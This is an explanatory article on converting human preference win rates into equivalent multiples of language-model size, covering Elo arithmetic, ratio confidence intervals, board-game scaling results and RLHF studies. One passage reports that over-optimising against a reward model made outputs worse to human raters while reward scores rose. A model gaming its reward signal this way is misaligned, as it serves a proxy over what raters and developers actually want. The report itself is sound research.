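# Can preference win rates be converted into equivalent gains in model size?

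## How a win rate is turned into a multiple of model size

Developers of AI language models sometimes state the benefit of a training method as a multiple of model size, saying that human raters find the resulting model as good as an ordinary model ten or a hundred times larger. The best-known case is InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI made by further training its earlier GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported that raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. Such claims are attractive because a multiple of model size is more useful than a preference percentage to someone planning a training budget. The calculation that converts one into the other is short, but it relies on several assumptions.

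Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A base model is trained only to predict the next piece of text in web pages and similar sources, not to do what a user asks. Developers turn it into an assistant through further training, which does not change the number of parameters. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people write good answers to sample requests and the model learns to imitate them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers the model has produced, and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

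Developers mostly use pairwise rating to find out whether the tuning helped. A rater sees two answers to the same prompt, without knowing which model wrote each, and picks the better one. Model A's win rate over model B is the share of comparisons that A wins. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a public website where visitors type any prompt and vote between two anonymous models. The site collects votes instead of scores because it is difficult to get a crowd to apply the same grading rubric.

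### From a win rate to a rating gap

The usual statistical tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor a single positive strength γ and sets the probability that i beats j at γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ). Elo ratings, familiar from chess, are the same strengths on a logarithmic scale: Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, write the rating as 400 · log₁₀(γ). If model A stands D points above model B, the expected win rate p of A over B is

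p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

and turning the formula round gives the gap from the win rate:

D = 400 · log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

The quantity p / (1 − p) is the odds of a win. At a 50% win rate, the odds are even and the rating difference D is zero. At 64%, the odds are 1.78 to 1 and D is 100 points. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, so the 1500 or so points that leaderboards add to every rating are arbitrary. With many models, a leaderboard fits all the ratings together by finding the values that make the recorded votes most probable.

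A win rate depends on how ties are counted. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), a study of a model that answers questions with the help of a web browser, counts a tie as half a win, and so does the leaderboard procedure in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026). If 100 comparisons produce 50 wins, 30 losses and 20 ties, this rule gives a win rate of 60% and a rating gap of 70 points, while leaving out the ties gives 62.5% and 89 points.

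### From a rating gap to a multiple

A rating gap is not yet a statement about size. For that one needs a size curve: the ratings of a series of untuned models that differ only in size, plotted against the logarithm of the number of parameters N. Where the points lie close to a straight line,

E = a + b · log₁₀(N)

and b is the number of rating points that a tenfold increase in parameters buys. There is some reason to hope for a straight line. If strength grows as a power of size, γ ∝ N^α, as Neumann and Gros propose for game-playing agents, then taking logarithms gives exactly this equation, with b = 400α.

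Now take an untuned model, and a tuned version of the same model that raters place D points higher. The equivalent size multiple, M, is the factor by which the untuned model would have to grow to earn the tuned version's rating. The rating has to rise by D, each tenfold step raises it by b, so the growth takes D/b tenfold steps:

M = 10^(D/b)

Substituting the formula for D gives M = (p / (1 − p))^(400/b). The multiple is the odds of winning raised to the power 400/b, which is large when the size curve is shallow. At b = 80, the power is 5.

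| Win rate over the untuned model of the same size | Rating gap D | M if b = 80 | M if b = 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 35 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 60% | 70 | 7.6 | 2.8 |
| 64% | 100 | 18 | 4.2 |
| 75% | 191 | 243 | 16 |
| 85% | 301 | 5,800 | 76 |
| 90% | 382 | 59,000 | 243 |

At b = 80, changing how ties are handled in the example above moves M from 7.6 to 13. When the size curve is shallow, even a small gain in win rate converts to a large multiple, and the curve may be shallow only because the raters could not tell the larger models apart.

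### The error on the multiple

Both D and b come from a finite number of votes. Suppose D is 100 with a standard error of 20, b is 80 with a standard error of 20, and the two errors are independent. The best estimate of D/b is 1.25, so M is 10^1.25, or about 18. The common way to put an error on a ratio is the delta method, which Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, calls the Taylor method. It replaces the ratio by a straight-line approximation near the estimate, and for independent errors it gives

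SE(D/b) ≈ (D/b) · √[(SE_D / D)² + (SE_b / b)²]

Here that is 1.25 × √(0.04 + 0.0625), or 0.40. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% range for D/b of 0.47 to 2.03, and raising ten to those powers gives a range for M of roughly 3 to 110. So an error of a fifth in one input and a quarter in the other leaves the multiple uncertain by a factor of six in each direction. (If the same votes feed both D and b, which is common, the formula needs a further term for their covariance.)

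Even this range is probably too narrow, because the delta method works badly when the denominator is noisy and close to zero, as b often is. Fieller's method, which is routine in drug testing and health economics, avoids the delta method's approximation. It tests every candidate value r for the ratio and keeps those for which D − r·b does not differ significantly from zero. With the same inputs, Fieller's range for M runs from about 4.6 to 424.

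If b is not significantly above zero, the range has no upper limit. If the standard error of b were 45 instead of 20, the votes would be compatible, at the 95% level, with a flat size curve. On a flat curve, no amount of extra size would match the tuned model, so no multiple above about 3.2 could be ruled out. *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (von Luxburg and Franz, 2007) shows this on a plot. With b on the horizontal axis and D on the vertical, the limits are the slopes of the two lines from the origin that just touch the ellipse of uncertainty around the estimate. Once the ellipse reaches the vertical axis, where b is zero, the slopes between those lines have no upper limit.

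An infinite interval is not a good reason to switch methods, because any procedure that always returns finite limits for a ratio can miss its stated confidence level by an arbitrary amount, according to a theorem Franz cites. Ordinary resampling of the votes does not help, since the standard percentile bootstrap has the same large-sample properties as the delta method, according to *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* (2019). A developer also can't publish only the multiples with finite ranges, because that selection can itself push the true confidence far below 95%.

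### When the conversion holds

The formula M = 10^(D/b) depends on five conditions. Ratings must rise with model size, and the matching size must fall within the range that raters judged. The size curve and the rating gap must come from the same raters and prompts. Rating gaps must add up across pairs of models, and the curves for tuned and untuned models must be parallel.

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) provides data for trying several of these methods. Contractors for the AI company Anthropic compared five models, from about 200 million to 52 billion parameters, all given the same long prompt of sample conversations. Ratings rose nearly linearly with the logarithm of size up to 13 billion parameters and then almost stopped rising. The 13-billion model beat the 200-million one 87% of the time, or about 180 Elo points per tenfold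 increase in size. The 52-billion model beat the 13-billion one only 55% of the time, or about 58 points per tenfold increase. Askell and colleagues attributed this small gap to the contractors' simple instructions and incentive to finish quickly, and did not believe that the two largest models were equally capable.

If a tuning method lifted the 13-billion-parameter model by 100 points with these raters, the steeper slope would make the gain equivalent to 3.6 times the parameters, or an untuned model of about 46 billion. But the raters put an actual 52-billion model only 35 points ahead of the 13-billion one, so even that larger model would fall short of the tuned one. Extending the shallower slope gives a multiple of 53 and a matching model of about 690 billion parameters, thirteen times the size of the largest model in the experiment. The two multiples differ because they come from different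 stretches of the curve, and according to Askell and colleagues, the upper, shallower stretch reflects the contractors' patience more than the models' quality.

Curves also shift between experiments. In a later Anthropic study, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) rated models of the same specifications and found the Elo scores "more compressed" than before. They pointed mainly to a changed text-generation setting, but said the pool of workers might also have changed, or the workers might have come to expect more after dealing mostly with better models before the test. Combining D from the earlier study with b from the later one would inflate the multiple.

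*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) provides much better evidence on voters' expectations. It analysed 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on models that never changed. In fourteen pairs of models that visitors judged often in both years, the share of votes calling both answers bad rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Among decisive votes, however, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. This is fairly good news for the conversion, provided that it excludes "both are bad" votes. If the stronger model wins 70% of decisive votes and an analyst counts each "both are bad" vote as half a win, the model's win rate falls from 66.9% to 65.3% only because voters have become harder to please. With b fixed at 80 from an earlier measurement, M falls from 34 to 24.

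The prompts can distort the comparison more than the raters do. Askell and colleagues left out models with no prompt because they would rarely keep to the format of a dialogue or stop at the right place. A size curve for raw base models on chat requests would therefore mostly measure format failures at every size, and a fine-tuned model's lead over them would mostly reflect that fine-tuning had fixed those failures.

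It is easier to check whether rating gaps add up. In the 2021 data, the 800-million model is rated 115 points above the 200-million one, and the 3-billion model 70 points above that. Together these gaps predict that the 3-billion model should beat the smallest 74% of the time, close to the actual 70%. The fit is worse for the largest models. Raters preferred the 52-billion model to the 13-billion one, yet the 52-billion model beat the smallest model 84% of the time and the 13-billion model beat it 87% of the time. Sampling noise may account for that. But *Elo Uncovered* (2023) reports that consistent ordering is not guaranteed for language models, and that ratings become unreliable when raters have not compared every pair, especially among models of similar quality. It also found that ratings depend on the order of the comparisons when Elo is updated after each contest, a problem that fitting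 all the votes at once removes. Chiang and colleagues note that their error bars stay valid in large samples even if the Bradley-Terry model is false. In that case, though, the rating is only a best-fitting average over opponents, and it can misstate the win rate for any particular pair, including the pair in a headline claim.

### Parallel curves and relative potency

Pharmacologists have used the same calculation for decades to measure relative potency. A laboratory applies a range of doses of a test sample and of a reference preparation to living cells or tissue, plots the response against the logarithm of the dose, and measures the horizontal distance between the two lines. According to *Bioassays*, a guidance text from Japan's drug regulator, PMDA, the relative potency is the antilogarithm of this distance, which equals the difference in intercepts divided by the common slope. With parameters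 in place of dose and ratings in place of response, the formula is 10^(D/b).

Drug testers check that the lines are parallel before they use the formula. Fleetwood, Bursa and Yellowlees (2015), in *Parallelism in Practice*, say it is established practice to check that the test sample responds like a diluted copy of the reference. If it does not, the ratio of equally effective doses changes with the level of effect, as *Comparison of null models for combination drug therapy* explains, so there is no single number to report. *Establishment of the first International Standard*, a study of reference materials for human antibodies against typhoid, reported no potency where the ratio of the slopes fell outside 0.80 to 1.25.

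Language model sizes span a much wider range than the typhoid laboratories' doses, so small differences in slope matter more. Suppose tuning adds 100 points at one billion parameters and the untuned slope is 80 points per tenfold increase in parameters. If the tuned slope is 100, a ratio the laboratories would barely have accepted, the gain grows to 140 points at 100 billion parameters and M rises from 18 to 56. If the tuned slope is 60, which they would have rejected, M falls to 5.6. A developer who quotes the multiple from a small model as a property of the method is assuming that the tuned and untuned slopes are equal.

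The multiple does seem to change with model size, at least on some measures. Bai and colleagues found that RLHF lowered the average accuracy of small models on standard language tests without worked examples, and raised that of large ones. On those tests, the same method would have a multiple below one at small sizes and above one at large sizes. The multiple may be more consistent across sizes when it is based on preference rather than accuracy, but checking this requires several tuned models of different sizes, and most claims rest on one or two.

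The Japanese text justifies the assumption of parallel curves by supposing that the sample and the reference contain the same active ingredient. That justification does not carry over to language models, because fine-tuning and adding parameters change a model in different ways. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) defines a "compute-equivalent gain", which is the same kind of multiple in units of training compute. It points out that improvements made after the main training are often specific to one domain, while the benefits of more training compute tend to be general. Even a well-measured M therefore applies to only one kind of prompt, and there is no reason to expect the tuned model to match the larger one on other kinds.

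### Bounds, margins and compute

Most published claims report only that raters preferred a small tuned model to a large untuned one, without using a size curve. If the curve rises, a win over an untuned model 100 times larger shows that M is greater than 100 but not by how much, so Davidson and colleagues treat such comparisons as lower bounds. How far M exceeds 100 depends on b. A 60% win rate over the larger model would put M at about 760 if b is 80 and about 280 if b is 160. If the curve is flat between the two sizes, the large model was no harder to beat than a small untuned one would have been, and the factor of 100 reflects only which model was chosen for the comparison.

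A win rate also measures only how often one answer is preferred, not by how much. A model that wins 64 comparisons narrowly and loses 36 by giving dangerous advice gets the same 100 points as one that wins 64 by a wide margin and loses 36 narrowly. Bai and colleagues let workers mark how strongly they preferred an answer, but dropped the weakest preferences from their datasets and weighted the rest equally. So if a trivial but obvious defect, such as running on after the answer is complete, decides 90% of the votes, fixing it is equivalent, by the table above, to making the model 59,000 times larger.

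How a multiple of parameters translates into compute depends on whether the larger models were also trained on more text. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text, a figure calculated from data that Askell and colleagues published. They trained every model on the same 400 billion tokens, so compute grew roughly in proportion to parameters, and their largest model had 264 times the parameters of the 197-million-parameter one and took about 255 times the compute. If a developer instead increases the text in proportion to the parameters, a model 100 times larger needs 10,000 times the compute. The multiple of 18 in the worked example therefore means 18 times the compute if the models behind the size curve were all trained on the same amount of text. If their text grew in proportion to their size, it means 316 times, with a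 95% range, by the delta method, of about 9 to 12,000. Squaring the multiple is not valid when b was measured on models trained on the same amount of text, because the larger models had no extra text to learn from.

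## Board games, where playing strength follows size

Converting win rates into model size comes closest to working in board games, because the rules determine the winner and researchers can train the same kind of program at many sizes. Most of the evidence comes from DeepMind's AlphaZero, a method in which a neural network learns a game by playing against itself. Before each move, the program searches possible continuations, using the network to evaluate the positions it reaches. The search finds better moves than the network would pick alone, and the network then trains on those moves.

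### Hex

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, applied this method to Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones trained about 200 agents on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, with networks ranging from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons each, and saved 2,800 versions during training. Pairs of versions played 1,024 games, half with each colour to cancel out the advantage of moving first.

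On every board, the best Elo rating achievable with a given amount of training compute stayed flat at the level of random play, then rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, and flattened again at perfect play. During the rise, ten times the compute added about 500 Elo points, whatever the size of the board. Larger boards only shifted the rise toward higher compute, and each extra row and column multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Low-compute experiments on small boards could therefore predict the results on larger ones.

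If a tenfold increase in compute adds 500 Elo points, an agent with twice its opponent's compute should win about 70% of games. Jones rounds this to two thirds and compares it to a toy game in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. If one player draws n numbers and the other m, each of the n + m numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so the odds are n to m. This means a tenfold increase in compute adds exactly 400 points. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, prove the same result for any system that makes independent attempts at a problem and keeps the best one. The Hex agents gained somewhat more from extra compute than players in the toy game would, and Jones treats the resemblance between the two as a coincidence until someone finds it in other games.

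Agents also play better when they use more compute to search longer during play. On the 9×9 board, ten times more training compensated for about fifteen times less computation during play. A rating gap can therefore be converted into training compute only if all the agents use the same amount of search. Otherwise, an agent that searched fifteen times longer than its rivals would seem to have had ten times the training.

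### Connect Four and Pentago

Jones measured compute, which combines the size of a network with the length of its training. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros separated the two. They trained AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and Pentago, a five-in-a-row game in which players rotate a quarter of the board after placing each marble. All the networks had the same number of layers, with widths from 4 to 256 neurons. Each network trained for 10,000 steps, and they repeated each run six times from different random starting points.

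Strength grew as a power of size, with an exponent of 0.88 for Connect Four and 0.87 for Pentago, or about 350 Elo points per tenfold increase in parameters. The expected score of a Connect Four agent with Nᵢ parameters against one with Nⱼ is therefore

p = 1 / (1 + (Nⱼ / Nᵢ)^0.88)

If the first agent is ten times larger, its odds of winning are 10^0.88, or 7.6 to 1, and it should score 88%. The calculation also works in reverse. If a new training trick lets an agent score 75% against an ordinary agent of the same size, its odds are 3 to 1. Since 3^(1/0.88) is 3.5, the trick is equivalent to having 3.5 times the parameters. On a size curve with a slope of 80 points, it would be equivalent to 243 times. Errors in the exponent also change the result less when the curve is steep. With an exponent of 0.75 instead of 0.88, the answer would only rise from 3.5 to 4.3.

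When the developer picks the best network size for each compute budget, playing strength in both games grows as compute to the power 0.55, and a 75% score corresponds to 7.4 times as much compute. This figure differs from the parameter multiple but doesn't contradict it, because the parameter multiple assumes that every network has trained until it stops improving, and a developer on a fixed budget would stop much earlier.

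Researchers can also skip the Elo formula and compare how much computation two methods need to reach the same strength. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports a 50-fold reduction in computation over comparable methods. Wu's program, KataGo, overtook the final version of ELF, an earlier program modelled on AlphaZero, after 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors. ELF had needed thousands of them for two weeks. This is the cleanest kind of compute-equivalent gain because it needs no size curve, but it requires training the weaker method all the way up to the matching strength.

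### Why the conversion works here

A win at Hex means the same thing whether the players are weak or strong. The agents came from one family and were trained with the same recipe, so few things besides size could explain a difference in rating between two sizes. The same matches can provide both the rating gap and the curve relating rating to size.

Having agents of many sizes also makes it possible to measure large differences in strength. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) point out in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that a win rate cannot pass 100%, while strength can keep growing. On the 9×9 Hex board, about 2,000 Elo points separate random from perfect play, so by the Elo formula the random player would win about one game in 100,000. Such wins are too rare to measure the gap well by playing the two against each other. With agents of every strength in between, the gap can be measured as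 a sum of small gaps, each estimated from a few hundred games.

This calculation is only right if rating gaps add up, which they don't always do in games. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) cites cases among Go programs and human chess players where A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) prove in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* that Elo can fail even in some games without such cycles. Jones therefore rated every agent a second time, using only its games against one top agent. The line stayed straight, though noisier, and the slope rose from 510 to 600 points. This makes little difference in Hex, where a 100-point lead is worth 1.6 times the compute on the first slope and 1.5 times on the second. With a slope of 80 points, the same proportional change would reduce the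 multiple from 18 to 12.

Neumann and Gros made a similar check in Connect Four, using a program that plays the game perfectly. They weakened this program to various degrees and rated their agents again by having them play only against these weakened versions. The exponent was almost the same.

Even in this setting, the curves for different kinds of training are not parallel. When Neumann and Gros rated their agents at earlier stages of training, the size curves were already straight but less steep, because longer training helped the large networks more than the small ones. If longer training is the improvement to be converted, its equivalent size multiple therefore grows with the network. In an extreme case, reported in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), a larger network replaced a smaller one and matched its strength but did not surpass it in the training time available.

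### Where the line bends, shifts or turns down

The largest Connect Four agents came within 10 points of the perfect solver, and at that level playing strength stopped rising with size. Neumann and Gros left those agents out of the fit. If a technique brought a small agent to perfect play, the gain would not correspond to a definite multiple of model size, because the agent would match every network large enough to play perfectly.

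Below that ceiling, the line seems to extend fairly well. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, tried the method on two single-player video games, Starpilot and Craftax. They compared pairs of agents on the same 1,024 game instances, counting the higher score on each as a win. Each tenfold increase in compute raised ratings by 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. They then forecast the ratings of agents with 100 times more compute than any in the fit. Both forecasts were about 80 points too high, which is equivalent to a little more than a factor of two in compute. That error is tolerable for a hundredfold extrapolation, but two overestimates could mean the curves were beginning to flatten.

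The slope differs between games. A 90% win rate corresponds to less than 6 times the compute in Hex but 54 times in Connect Four. Neumann and Gros could not explain the difference, but suggested it might come from the games or from Jones making networks deeper as well as wider.

The slope also varies within a single game. When Neumann and Gros gave every Connect Four agent the same computation per move, instead of the same number of search steps, the slope became much shallower and the largest networks fell below the line. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) later varied how randomly the agents chose moves during rating games. The slope changed even within a range where the agents were as likely as before to find the best move.

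The same 2024 study has the clearest case of strength falling as size increases. In checkers and in Oware, a game of sowing and capturing seeds, ratings rose steadily with the number of parameters and then dropped. The drop did not come from reaching perfect play, because a second set of Oware agents, trained with different settings, reached higher ratings. In both games the pieces gradually leave the board, so many games pass through the same few endings, which become some of the most common positions in training. The largest Oware networks were better than smaller ones at judging these endings but worse at judging openings. During training, the largest network's error on openings first fell and then rose again. Openings matter more to playing strength, because even a poorly guided search can usually find the best move in a nearly empty position. Neumann and Gros hypothesize that the large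 networks forgot the openings while fitting the endings, but leaving late positions out of the training data did not fix the problem.

With a curve like this, a rating can't always be converted into a single model size. A rating below the peak can correspond to two sizes, one on each side of the peak, and a rating above it corresponds to none. So no network from the first set of Oware agents, however large, could match the best network in the second.

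### The same chess models against different opponents

Chess shows how much depends on the opponents, even when the rules decide every game. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained three networks, with 9, 136 and 270 million parameters, to choose moves without any search. In a tournament among chess programs, their ratings were 2025, 2259 and 2299. Against bots on the website Lichess, they were 2054, 2156 and 2299. *CHSM8* (2026) later rated searchless networks of the two larger sizes in a different pool of programs, and the smaller one came out slightly ahead, at 2431 to 2418. Dividing the rating gaps by the logarithm of the size ratios gives these slopes:

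| Opponents | Elo points per tenfold, 9 to 136 million | Elo points per tenfold, 136 to 270 million |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament in Ruoss and colleagues | 198 | 134 |
| Bots on Lichess | 86 | 480 |
| Pool in *CHSM8* | not rated | −44 |

The last column is noisy because the two networks differ in size by only a factor of two, and the −44 is well within the margin of error around zero. But a developer with only these two sizes would have no better estimate. A 100-point improvement to the 136-million network would be worth 5.6 times the parameters on the tournament slope and 1.6 times on the Lichess slope. In the third pool, it could not be converted into a multiple of parameters.

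Mixing ratings from different pools of opponents gives a worse estimate. The largest network had a rating of 2299 against bots and 2895 against people. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost positions that bots would play on, that bots punish tactical mistakes more severely, and that the two groups play each other too rarely for their ratings to be comparable. An analyst who looked up the rating against people on the tournament's size curve would conclude that the network played like one about 1,600 times larger.

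### What a verdict on two essays lacks

A developer of language models could reproduce most of these conditions, at some expense, by training one family of models at many sizes with the same recipe and using the same raters and prompts throughout. But human preferences don't provide an objective winner, as board games do. No rule determines whether a person was right to prefer one essay to another, and the standard may change as the essays get better. Liu and colleagues applied Elo ratings to open-ended tasks, but they avoided human judgment by choosing tasks that a fixed program could score.

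Chess researchers can also tell when a convenient measure has misled them, because they can have the models play each other. In *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), the self-play training run with the best score on chess puzzles, 94.9%, produced a model no stronger than the one it started from. A more extreme version still solved 83% of the puzzles but lost 933 of 1,000 games to the original. Raters comparing two essays may reward something as narrow as puzzle-solving, but researchers have no equivalent of a chess game to check those preferences against.

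In Connect Four, comparison with a perfect solver showed that the curve of playing strength against size flattened because the agents had almost nothing left to learn. Essays have no perfect solver, so when a curve drawn from raters' votes flattens, researchers can't check the cause in this way.

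## Summaries and chat assistants rated at several sizes, 2020 and 2022

Two early studies of language models resemble the board-game experiments more closely than most, because people rated both the tuned models and their baselines at more than one size. Their results can be used to check whether a multiple measured on a small model also holds for a large one. Many later preference studies use a language model as the judge, as *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) does, or adjust the scores for the style of the answers, as *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) does.

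### Summarising Reddit posts

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained OpenAI models to summarise Reddit posts in under 48 tokens. A model's score was the share of comparisons in which raters preferred its summary to one written by the person who wrote the post. The researchers first trained models of up to 13 billion parameters to imitate these human summaries, then applied RLHF to the models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters.

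Raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries to the human ones 61% of the time. For a supervised model ten times larger, the figure was 43%. On the Elo scale, the small model is 78 points above the human summaries and the large one is 49 points below them. If these gaps can be added, the small model leads by 127 points and would win about 67% of direct comparisons. Because the baseline is a supervised model, the size multiple measures only what RLHF adds to supervised fine-tuning.

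This result puts M above 10, provided that ratings rise with size. A closer estimate requires the slope of the supervised curve, and the slope of the feedback curve can serve as a substitute. The feedback model with 6.7 billion parameters scored 70%, so the feedback curve rose by about 98 rating points per tenfold increase in parameters. If the supervised curve had the same slope, M would be about 200, and the matching supervised model would have 260 billion parameters, 20 times as many as the largest model in the study. If the supervised curve were twice as steep, M would be 45.

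The feedback models' lead came partly from length, because raters tended to prefer longer summaries and these models learned to write close to the limit. Stiennon and colleagues corrected for this with a regression that predicted each vote from the two models' identities and the ratio of their summaries' lengths, then set the lengths equal. The correction lowered the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model's score from 70% to 65%. At that size, length accounted for about a third of the gap between the feedback and supervised models. If it also accounted for a third of the 127 points, M would fall from 200 to about 70.

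The raters were unusually well prepared. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the company hired about 80 contractors, paid them by the hour and gave them regular feedback. The contractors wrote down what they thought each summary meant before they saw the original post, which exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post would miss. On one set of comparisons, the contractors agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73%.

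Agreement between researchers ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to 80% on the easiest, and reached about 95% when they discussed the comparisons first. The increase with discussion suggests that many disagreements came from oversights rather than differences in taste, though one researcher may also have persuaded another. If such oversights are more common when both summaries are good, they would flatten the top of the size curve.

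The gain from RLHF also depends on how far a developer optimizes against the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of models against an early version of their reward model, letting each move further than the last from the supervised starting point. Human preference for the models first rose and then fell, and by the end of the series the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the raters' choices. So D is the gain at the setting the developer chose, and a different setting would give a different multiple.

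Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using four random seeds for each size. Win rates over the human-written summaries again rose with size, which supports the upward slope of the feedback curve. But GPT-3.5 judged the summaries, so the size of the slope in this experiment can't be combined with a rating gap from human votes.

### The same models on news articles

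Stiennon and colleagues also had their models summarise news articles, without further training, and asked the contractors to score the summaries from 1 to 7. These scores allow a better test because they cover three kinds of model at two sizes. The untuned models had examples of good summaries in their prompts.

| Training | 1.3 billion parameters | 6.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 4.11 | 4.60 |
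| Supervised on Reddit | 4.26 | 4.41 |
| Feedback on Reddit | 4.86 | 5.25 |

These scores can be converted in the same way as Elo ratings if they also rise in a straight line with the logarithm of model size. For untuned models, the slope is 0.69 points per tenfold increase in parameters. The feedback model beats the untuned one by 0.75 points at the smaller size, which gives an M of 12, and by 0.65 points at the larger size, which gives an M of 8.8. The slope of the feedback curve is 0.80 times that of the untuned curve, right at the limit of what the typhoid laboratories would have accepted. This is fairly good evidence that the curves are parallel, though it comes from only two sizes, the minimum needed to compare slopes.

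The results change when supervised models are the baseline. Their scores rose by only 0.15 points between the two sizes, compared with 0.39 for the feedback models, so the curves are far from parallel. M is about 710 at the smaller size and 9,700 at the larger. These figures are also very sensitive to small changes in the scores. If the larger supervised model had scored 0.1 points higher, M at the smaller size would have been 51. If the supervised slope on Reddit posts were as shallow relative to the feedback slope as it is here, the M of 200 calculated above would become about 24,000.

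Length also affects the scores. Stiennon and colleagues estimated how much each model's score rose for every 100 extra characters, so all six models can be compared at a common length of 150 characters.

| Baseline for the feedback model | M at 1.3 billion | M at 6.7 billion | M at 1.3 billion, equal length | M at 6.7 billion, equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 12 | 8.8 | 5.8 | 4.3 |
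| Supervised on Reddit | 710 | 9,700 | 27 | 280 |

Holding length equal roughly halves the multiples over untuned models and divides those over supervised models by about 30. The multiple for the same two feedback models can therefore be 4 or nearly 10,000, depending on the baseline and the treatment of length. The first row deserves more weight because its curve has a clear slope to divide by, but every matching model in the table lies outside the range of sizes the contractors scored.

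Supervised training on Reddit posts raised the 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on news by 0.15 points but lowered the 6.7-billion-parameter model's by 0.19. On the size curve for untuned models, the gain was equivalent to having 1.7 times as many parameters, and the loss to having about half as many.

In the news test, the contractors gave the highest average score, 6.23, to the first three sentences of each article, which were copied without using a model. The reference summaries, written by people, averaged 5.54. On the untuned curve, copying three sentences is equivalent to making the 6.7-billion model about 230 times larger, or 1.6 trillion parameters. The copied sentences were 50% longer than the reference summaries, but even at equal length they would have scored 5.68. When the researchers examined 20 cases in which the copied sentences won easily, they found that 13 of the reference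 summaries left out a key point, often because their writers assumed that readers had seen the headline. The contractors' judgments were therefore reasonable, but a size multiple based on them has little to do with what a model of 1.6 trillion parameters could do.

### Chat assistants with up to 52 billion parameters

Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers rate Anthropic's chat models in live conversations. Two models answered each message, and the worker picked the better answer before continuing. Workers mostly decided for themselves what "helpful" meant. They agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, well below the rate for OpenAI's contractors.

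The baseline was a series of context-distilled models, trained to answer as if given the long prompt of sample conversations from the 2021 study. Bai and colleagues plotted Elo ratings against size for these models and for RLHF models, and described the two lines as "roughly parallel". They also wrote of "large effective gains in model size" from RLHF.

They proposed an explanation for the parallel lines. During RLHF, the score r from the reward model rose approximately as

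r ≈ r₀ + k · √KL

Here r₀ is the score before RLHF, and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's answers have moved from those of its starting point. When Bai and colleagues trained and evaluated every size with the same reward models, k was about the same for all of them. Models of different sizes that move equally far then gain about the same reward. One unit of reward corresponds to 174 Elo points, so a one-unit gain would raise the whole size curve by 174 points. A developer could then predict a large model's rating after RLHF by adding the gain measured on a small model to the large model's untuned rating.

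The evidence for this is mixed. Some of the smaller models were unstable in training, and the researchers had to stop some runs early. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) later found that, with a fixed reward model, larger models benefited less from RLHF. In that case, the curves for models with and without RLHF converge, and if the baseline curve is straight, RLHF is equivalent to a smaller multiple of model size as models grow.

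Even perfectly parallel curves don't guarantee a constant multiple, because the baseline may bend. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* provides win rates between neighbouring sizes, which can stand in for the baseline. Suppose that RLHF adds 150 points at every size, equivalent to a 70% win rate over the baseline model. Reading across to the untuned model with the same rating gives these results:

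| Tuned model | Matching untuned model | M |
|---|---|---|
| 197 million | 1.5 billion | 7.5 |
| 810 million | 8 billion | 9.9 |
| 2.7 billion | 52 billion | 19 |
| 13 billion | larger than any rated | more than 4 |

The gain is the same in every row, but M more than doubles from the first row to the third, mainly because ratings level off above 13 billion parameters. Askell and colleagues attributed this levelling off to their raters. The votes give only a lower bound for the 13-billion-parameter model.

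These figures combine an assumed gain with a curve from the earlier study, and the later study's ratings were more compressed. If compression shrinks every gap by the same proportion, D and b shrink together and M stays the same, as long as both come from the same study. Taking them from different studies can change M. If the later scale were 30% more compressed, a gain of 150 points on it would equal 214 points on the earlier one, and M for the smallest model would be 20 instead of 7.5.

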